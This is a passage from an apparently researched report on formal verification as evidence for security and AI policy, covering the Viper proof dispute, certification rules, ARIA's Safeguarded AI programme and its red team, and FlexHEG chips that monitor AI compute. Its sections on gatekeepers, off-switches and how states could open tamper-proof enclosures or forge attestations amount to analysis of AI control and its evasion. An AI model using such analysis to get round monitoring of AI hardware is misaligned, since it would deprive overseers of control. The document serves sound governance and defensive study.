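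On a team building the valve link, the waterworks engineers could decide which commands are allowed and write examples of commands that the gate must pass and others that it must block. An AI system could draft the formal specification. A verification expert would test it against those examples and then lock it, so that the AI could change the program and the proof but not the theorem. If proofs took little labor, it would be practical to revise the specification several times, because each revision would no longer take a person-year of work.

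## Policy uses of demonstrations and the risk of overstated claims

If AI makes proofs cheap, many more suppliers will offer "verified" products to officials who cannot read the theorems behind them. The British defence ministry was in a dispute over such a product more than thirty years ago. Its Royal Signals and Radar Establishment had designed a processor called Viper for equipment whose failure could kill people. Promoters described Viper as the first commercially available microprocessor with both a formal specification and a proof that the chip conformed to it.

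### What the Viper proofs covered

The designers described Viper at four levels, and a complete proof would have joined them in a chain:

Beh(logic gates) ⊆ Beh(block model) ⊆ Beh(major-state machine) ⊆ Beh(top-level specification)

The top-level specification gives the effect of each instruction on the registers and memory. The major-state machine divides an instruction into steps, such as fetching it from memory and carrying it out. The block model shows the processor's main parts and how they connect. Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used the HOL proof assistant to prove that the major-state machine matches the top-level specification, and later proved some properties of the block model. The designers relied largely on simulating selected cases to check the gates.

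Cohn explained the limits of this work in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989). Even a finished chain of proofs would only have related one description of Viper to another. Every description of a physical chip leaves something out, and no proof can show that what remains is accurate. She warned that the word "verified" could give people a false sense of security.

NASA commissioned a review from Computational Logic, the company behind the FM9001. The reviewers, Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, reported in 1991 that nobody had completed a proof from the gates to the top-level specification. Cohn's first proof had no formal connection with the other attempts. None of those attempts dealt with resetting the processor, memory timeouts, forced errors or the mode for running one instruction at a time. The top-level specification also did not cover external events, which a processor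 that controls equipment has to react to.

Charter Technologies, a small company with a licence to exploit Viper, sued the ministry in 1991, alleging that the ministry had misrepresented the chip and the proof. The ministry contested the claim. Charter went out of business before the hearing, so no court ruled on it. In 1987, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and two colleagues had predicted that a court would one day have to decide what counts as a proof. MacKenzie tells the story of the Viper dispute in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001).

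MacKenzie shows that the two sides meant different things by "proof". Viper's critics meant a formal proof, in which every step follows from stated rules and a machine can check it. Some of its defenders meant the kind of argument that mathematicians publish, and pointed out that most of mathematics would count as unproved by the stricter standard. The ministry's 1991 draft standard for safety-critical software distinguished "formal proof" from "rigorous argument". This distinction would have settled only part of the dispute, because by either standard an argument that ends at a model of the gates cannot show that the manufactured chip meets its specification.

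### Fetzer's argument and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer had made a more general version of this point in *Program Verification* (1988). If a program is written for an abstract machine whose behaviour is defined by axioms, it is possible to prove what the program does. But the same program can also run on a physical machine, and only observation, which never gives certainty, can show whether that machine obeys the axioms. Fetzer concluded that verification could not, even in principle, guarantee how a program will perform on a real computer.

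Ten computer scientists, including several leading verification researchers, wrote an angry letter to the journal. They said Fetzer had misunderstood the field's aims, and criticised the editors for publishing his article. They considered it obvious that a proof about a program assumes a working machine.

John Dobson and Brian Randell took a different view in *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality* (1989). They accepted that specialists knew the limits of their proofs, but thought the field's public image had led outsiders to expect more, so that outsiders could reasonably have believed the claims Fetzer attacked. The advertising for Viper supports their view. The logician Jon Barwise replied that Fetzer's argument applies to all applied mathematics. Engineers, for example, calculate the load on a bridge from a model of steel, even though the model is not the bridge itself.

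Fetzer's point concerns a proof's assumptions, which always include that the machine behaves like the model. The proof can still be useful, but a buyer who receives it without the list of assumptions can't tell how much doubt is left.

### Where certification rules accept proofs

The Common Criteria have seven assurance levels. At the sixth, the developer has to supply a formal model of the security policy. The seventh, "formally verified design and tested", adds a formal specification of the product's functions, a formal description of its high-level design, and a proof that the two correspond. Evaluators also attack the product. The developer has to show how the code relates to the design but does not have to prove anything about the code, so a product can reach the highest level with less proof than seL4 has.

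Few products reach level 7. The Dutch company Fox-IT achieved it with a data diode, a device that passes data in only one direction. It has a light source on the sending side and a light sensor on the receiving side, so there is no path back. A waterworks could use one to send readings to a control room without opening a way in for attackers, but it could not receive commands through the diode. The diode reached level 7 because its function is so simple, which suggests that requiring level 7 for ordinary products would mostly lead to products with very limited functions.

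The level alone also doesn't identify which property the evaluators examined. The property is described in a separate document, the security target, which the developer usually writes. Two firewalls can have certificates at the same level for different properties and against different attackers. Under the scheme's 2014 agreement, member countries generally recognise each other's certificates only up to the second level, or for products evaluated against a jointly written set of requirements. The American part of the scheme has stopped using the levels and evaluates products against such requirements instead.

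The rules for aircraft software are more specific about what a proof can replace. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the aviation standard DO-178C, lets a developer use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. The developer must use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, justify the claim that the method never reports a property as true when it might be false, and state and justify every assumption. If the proof is about source code, the developer must also either show that the property still holds after compilation or test the compiled program. The developer must still run some tests on the actual aircraft computer, because no proof about the program can show that it works with that hardware.

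Airbus was already using proofs this way before the supplement appeared. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) describes how Airbus engineers replaced tests of individual functions with proofs in some programs. DO-333 is a better model for policy than the Common Criteria levels because it gives credit for proving a specific property and leaves the other requirements in place. However, aviation safety standards mostly deal with faults rather than attacks. The buyer of a secure camera, unlike an airline, might have reason to suspect that an enemy chose the software supplier's compiler.

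### Procurement and product security in the US, UK and EU

The strongest official support for formal methods came in February 2024, when the White House Office of the National Cyber Director published *Back to the Building Blocks*. The report asked software makers to move to languages that prevent memory errors. It also recommended formal methods, either built into developers' everyday tools or applied by using core components that have already been verified. It cited spacecraft software as a case where changing the language might not be sufficient or possible.

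The report created no duties, so a later government did not have to repeal it. It is still available in the archive of the Biden White House's website. In June 2025 President Trump removed several of his predecessor's requirements for proof of secure software development from federal cybersecurity policy. This proof consisted of signed statements about how a company works, not mathematics. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the memorandum that had required agencies to collect security declarations from their suppliers, though agencies can still ask for them. The advice on programming languages has lasted longer, and the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, repeated it in June 2025. No general federal rule requires a buyer to ask for a formal proof or to prefer a product that has one.

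Britain once went further than any of its allies in requiring formal methods. The defence ministry's 1991 draft standard required formal specification and proof for safety-critical software, and a 1997 version kept formal methods for the most critical cases. In 2004 the ministry replaced this with a standard that lets suppliers choose their own methods and justify them. Current British law on connected consumer products, in force since April 2024, sets simpler requirements. Makers of cameras and similar devices may not use the same factory password on every unit, and must say how to report a vulnerability and how long they will provide updates. A voluntary code for software suppliers followed in 2025, and it does not require proofs either.

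The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers both proposed demonstrators. It lists home security cameras among its "important" products, and puts firewalls and hypervisors in a stricter class whose makers need an outside assessment. A camera maker can assess its own product if it follows the official European standards in full. Products must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market, and makers must provide security updates. Most of these duties start in December 2027, but makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026.

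The Act does not require formal verification. A maker could offer a proof as evidence of secure design but would still have the same duties on reporting and updates. Keeping those duties is sensible because most of the faults in libcrux and lean-zip were outside the proved code. However, a maker who pays for a proof gets little regulatory benefit from it. The European certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, which has operated since February 2025, ranks products mainly by the strength of the attacker that evaluators considered.

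A demonstrator could influence these rules by showing a regulator that a requirement is achievable, such as a proof of memory safety for every parser in a firewall. EverParse is already evidence that this one is. A demonstrator could also show what meeting the requirement costs, which matters more to a regulator deciding whether small companies could comply. To show the cost, the builders would have to publish their hours, computing bills and failures as well as the theorem.

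### ARIA's change of plan

The largest public attempt to produce such evidence is ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Ammann writes in the revised plan of May 2026 that the programme began in 2024 with a more ambitious aim. It was meant to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. ARIA intended to give £18 million to one organisation for the necessary machine learning.

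In November 2025 ARIA cancelled that grant. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, told an ARIA interviewer that four or five frontier models in a row had exceeded his expectations. He expected that many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would arrive anyway, and thought it more likely than not that he would have rejected every applicant. The money went to tools for writing and checking formal models. ARIA later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks and moved to cybersecurity.

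The reasons were partly political. According to Ammann's programme page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper is of little use against someone who can run a similar model without it. Ammann also thinks international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely to come in time, and so prioritises making society more resilient.

Ammann lists "discursive impact" as one of three ways the programme could have an effect. Deployed systems with guarantees would change what people working on AI safety, engineering, governance and standards believe is achievable. Goldhaber and Omohundro wanted something similar from the demonstrators in the original plan. Accuracy is unusually important when a system is meant to change beliefs, because an exaggerated description of it can appear to achieve that purpose.

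### Building teams and a red team

The call for proposals of 20 May 2026 offers £20 million in total. Three to six building teams are to receive about £2.5 to £3.5 million each to write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and one independent red team is to receive about £2 to £3 million to attack the results. Ammann expects each building team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average eight-week cycle. Each cycle has six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack and one for review. The work ends in November 2027.

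The examples of suitable targets include a server for SSH, the protocol administrators use to control most remote machines. Another is software that manages a network of WireGuard connections and decides which devices may reach which others. Its specification would require that only authorised devices learn about and reach the machines the policy permits, including after someone revokes a device's access. The proof would not cover the tunnels themselves or the issuing of identities, so the theorem would still hold if an administrator gave an identity to the wrong person.

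Ammann carefully limits one claim to "pure cyber", attacks that consist of sending data to running code. This excludes social engineering, wrong configuration, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. Ammann also claims, carelessly, that once an implementation provably stays within its specified behaviour, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find". KRACK consisted entirely of radio messages, and it contradicted neither of the proofs about Wi-Fi. Later in the same document, Ammann accepts that such proofs can leave attacks possible, listing incomplete specifications, missing attack paths and failed assumptions as the reasons for having a red team.

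The estimate that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds is also generous. It is based on a total cost of cyberattacks of several trillion pounds a year, with 30 to 40% attributed to pure cyber. That percentage is based on two industry reports that mainly classify break-ins by how attackers got in, so applying it to the total cost assumes that all kinds of attack cost the same on average. A few verified components would also remove only part of that cost, and only where people installed them.

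The exercise's design is stronger than these claims. The red team can watch the builders throughout the six weeks before it attacks, and the builders have to publish their specifications and proofs. Ammann rejects proposals whose claims are "vague, inflated, or poorly scoped", and judges the results by criteria that include how complete the specification is, how realistic the threat model is, what assumptions remain and how well the system performs under attack.

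ARIA's red team has only one week per cycle to attack three to five different systems, plus whatever it learned by watching, whereas HACMS gave its red team six weeks. If four teams complete seven cycles each, the red team's budget comes to roughly £70,000 to £110,000 per exercise. AI tools will let the red team do more with that money, but the call doesn't mention planting known flaws to measure the attackers' skill. ARIA could add this cheaply, since the builders start a new target every eight weeks.

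ARIA had planned to notify the first applicants by 31 July and start work on 1 September. In autumn 2026, according to Ammann's programme page, the successful teams were still to be named "in the coming months", so there were no public awards or results to assess. ARIA reopened the call for building teams on 4 September, with a cut-off of 31 October and decisions due on 30 November. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertises the same amount per team for that round. ARIA may make no awards in a given round.

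### Checking agreements about AI chips

Some researchers want to use verified devices to check whether countries or companies keep agreements about AI, which is a much harder task. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, including Ammann and Dalrymple, set out the best-known design, FlexHEG, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first of three reports. FlexHEG adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The processor monitors how the owner uses the chip and can enforce rules, and the enclosure protects the chip and processor against tampering. The hardware and firmware designs would be open, so that parties who distrust each other could each inspect them and check proofs about them.

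In the most thorough version, the guarantee processor sits on the chip's data paths, so all data entering or leaving the chip passes through it. The second report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), suggests that such mechanisms could be ready by 2027. The third covers international agreements. These could either let the parties confirm each other's claims or have the chips enforce common rules, which could be changed through cryptographically signed updates.

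An earlier demonstrator shows how a description can overstate a system's security. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) presents a prototype, built with Mithril Security, for leasing an AI model to a borrower whom the model's owner doesn't trust. The borrower runs the model on its own computer, inside the protected part of an Intel processor. The owner wants to keep the model secret, get reliable reports of how much the borrower uses it, and have an off-switch that the borrower can't remove.

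The Future of Life Institute describes this as enforcement with "hardware guarantees", but does not claim a formal proof. It says the prototype is not necessarily ready for use because of its speed and because some hardware attacks still need countermeasures. The hardware attacks turned out to matter most, because the borrower has the computer and the 2025 attacks on confidential computing needed little more than physical access and cheap equipment. The prototype showed that the software parts work together, but a policymaker who remembered only the word "guarantees" would have overestimated its security.

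Before a treaty relied on a FlexHEG device, a demonstrator would have to show that the device can express the treaty's rule. For example, the treaty might ban training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second does about 8.6 × 10^21 in 100 days, so about 11,600 chips together would reach the limit in that time. Proving that every chip counts its own operations correctly would not reveal a violation spread across them. The specification also has to define when separate chips are working on the same run, and the devices have to exchange enough information to determine this, even if the owner splits the run to hide the connection.

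The demonstrator would also have to resist a government, which can buy many devices and practise on them. Suppose an enclosure defeats 99 attempts out of 100. A state that tries to open 1,000 devices can expect about ten successes, and has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of none. Ten unsupervised chips are useless for a run that needs 11,600. But if the secret in one device lets its owner forge reports for others, as the attestation keys extracted in the TEE.fail attack did, a single success is enough. So each device needs its own key, and the testers should show that opening the first hundred makes the next no easier. A monitoring body also has to learn quickly about missing or opened devices, which depends on inspections rather than mathematics.

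Other requirements lie outside the device. The parties need to know how many capable chips exist without the enclosure, since a country could follow the rules on monitored chips and train on the others. They need samples of the manufactured chips to compare with the published design. They also have to agree on who can sign an update. A government that could sign alone could switch off another's chips, but if every party had to sign, any one of them could block the repair of a security hole. A proof can show that the firmware accepts only updates with the required signatures, but the parties have to negotiate whose signatures are required.

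None of this makes the proposal unreasonable. Arms-control inspectors have always worked with imperfect instruments, and a device that makes cheating slow, expensive and likely to be noticed can support an agreement. Aarne and Petrie argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that a comprehensive agreement could be stable under reasonable assumptions about what states want. A demonstrator should therefore show how long cheating would take and how soon others would notice. A claim that cheating is impossible would be disproved the first time someone opened a device's enclosure, and the agreement might then collapse.

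### The case against proofs as a basis for AI policy

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) replies to the papers on provable and guaranteed safe AI. He accepts that formal verification works for some software, but denies that it can give strong guarantees about what AI does in the physical world. A proof is about symbols, which someone has to connect to real things. For the threats that worry people most, such as an AI that designs a dangerous molecule, this would require models of the human body far beyond present biology. Even with good models, one would have to measure the state of the world in great detail before a proof could help predict what happens next.

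Dickson also questions whether AI will soon remove these obstacles. An AI system that is good at proofs can search for them faster, but it cannot deduce missing measurements. An AI system that could model bodies and societies in the necessary detail would probably already be powerful enough to be dangerous. Anyone can check a proof, but doing so doesn't confirm that its premises are true of the machine in front of them, so a country that received a proof about a foreign data centre would still have to send inspectors.

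This last point weakens one of the main political arguments for proofs, that rivals can check them without trusting each other. Rivals can check the theorem this way, but they need access to a particular building to confirm that the theorem applies to it, and negotiations usually fail over access.

Hatfield-Dodds objects on different grounds, writing that safety is a property of a whole system, including "the surrounding social and technical context", so a proof about one part cannot guarantee it. As an exercise, he asks for a world model and a safety specification that would block dangerous outcomes from a biology laboratory without blocking the legitimate research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on altering wild species and on preventing engineered pandemics. The same technique can serve legitimate research or cause harm, and the danger may depend on who reads the results.

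Suppose gate B at the waterworks refuses any command that would open more than three valves at once. During a flood the operators need to open five, so an engineer bypasses the gate by connecting a laptop directly to the pumps, and nobody removes it afterward. The theorem about the gate is still true, but the waterworks is now less secure than it was without the gate. Finding this danger takes someone who knows how the staff work under pressure.

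Omohundro told Wei Dai that early projects would aim at modest goals, such as showing that a voting mechanism works as intended. Dai replied that this was feasible but no substitute for pausing AI development, because it would not address threats such as AI-designed biological weapons. Another participant in the discussion thought that requiring proofs for every potentially dangerous use would almost certainly leave an AI developer hopelessly uncompetitive.

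### The proponents' replies

Omohundro replied to Dai that the modest goals were only for the first stage. He thought the more advanced proposals needed a layer of hardware and software that nobody can break, so that layer had to be built first. He had signed the open letter calling for a pause and thought it had started a useful discussion, but he did not believe it had slowed development. He proposed using any time gained from a pause to build this infrastructure.

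He also argues that no one has to prove anything about the large neural network itself. The AI system can be opaque, provided that it produces a small program or control policy for the task and a proof that this program meets the safety requirements. If it can't, people should not let it act in a dangerous setting. This answers the complaint that neural networks are too complex to verify, but not Dickson's objection, because the proof about the small program still needs a model of the setting in which the program acts.

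Goldhaber replied to Hatfield-Dodds that the 2024 paper presents its approach as one route among several and leaves open whether another would be easier. On that reading, the two have little to disagree about in principle, because Hatfield-Dodds supports the agenda as part of a varied programme of research and wants formal verification to complement tests and experiments.

The critics have the stronger argument about AI in general, and the proponents have the stronger one about infrastructure. Dickson's objections become more serious as a specification has to describe more of the world. For now, they rule out a proof that an AI system will not harm anyone, but they barely affect a proof that a parser stays inside its memory. The Nitro Isolation Engine is a commercial example that falls between these cases. Policymakers should therefore treat a verified firewall as evidence about firewalls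 and require separate evidence for claims about safe AI in general. Supporters who let an audience draw the broader conclusion without correcting it are repeating the mistake made with Viper.

### A standard for reporting verified systems

A short public statement with six entries would prevent many exaggerated claims about verified systems. Four entries answer the questions to ask of any such system: what property was proved, which layers the proof covers, what attacker it considers and what it assumes. The other two cover unproved parts and independent attacks. The criteria in Ammann's call cover similar topics, so teams funded by ARIA could supply such a statement with little extra work. The table shows the six entries for Viper, as outsiders understood it in 1991.

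| Entry | What to report | Viper |
|---|---|---|
| Property | What the theorem states, in words that a buyer can compare with the need | Each instruction changes registers and memory as specified |
| Layers | The highest and lowest descriptions that a checked proof connects | Top-level specification to major-state machine, with partial results about the block model |
| Attacker | What the attacker can see, touch and do | None considered |
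| Assumptions | Everything that must hold outside the proof, with the evidence for each item | The gate-level design matches the higher levels, and the chip matches the design |
| Unproved parts | Code and circuits without a proof that can still break the property | The links below the major-state machine; reset, timeouts and forced errors |
| Independent attack | Who tried to break the system, for how long, under what rules, and what they found | No attack; one outside review of the proofs |

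Charter might still have bought the licence after reading the last column, but it could hardly have complained about the claims.

To be useful, such a statement has to name the exact version and configuration, because the proofs for seL4 differ between processors. It should say whether anyone outside the project has rerun the proof checker with every check switched on, which would have exposed the skipped parts of libcrux. The supplier should update the statement whenever the product changes, and the entry on attacks should include successful ones. A regulator could ask for all this without requiring proofs. Suppliers without a proof would have to leave the first two entries empty.

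The entry on assumptions also allows a rough calculation. Suppose the security of gate B rests on five of them: the chip matches its design, the right program is in memory, the key is secret, the list of allowed commands contains no dangerous one, and nobody has opened the box. Let F₁ to F₅ be the events that each of these fails during the gate's first year. For any events at all, the chance that at least one occurs is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. This is called the union bound:

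P(F₁ or F₂ or … or F₅) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(F₅)

If each of the five assumptions had a hypothetical 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails would be at most 5%, whether or not the failures are connected. It would be about 4.9% (1 − 0.99^5) if the failures were independent and 1% if they always happened together.

The proof adds only a sixth term to this sum, the chance of a mistake in the checker, which is probably far smaller than the others. Replacing a very good checker with a perfect one would therefore change the bound almost not at all. If the waterworks engineers put the chance of a mistake in the list of commands at 20% and left the other four at 1% each, the bound would rise to 24%, and they would know to work on that list next.

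The probabilities assigned to deliberate attacks are less trustworthy than those assigned to accidents, because an attacker who finds out that the box is easy to open will open it, however unlikely the engineers thought that was. The figure for one gate also can't be applied to a whole country. If 1,000 waterworks install gates with the same list of allowed commands, a dangerous command in that list is a fault in all 1,000.
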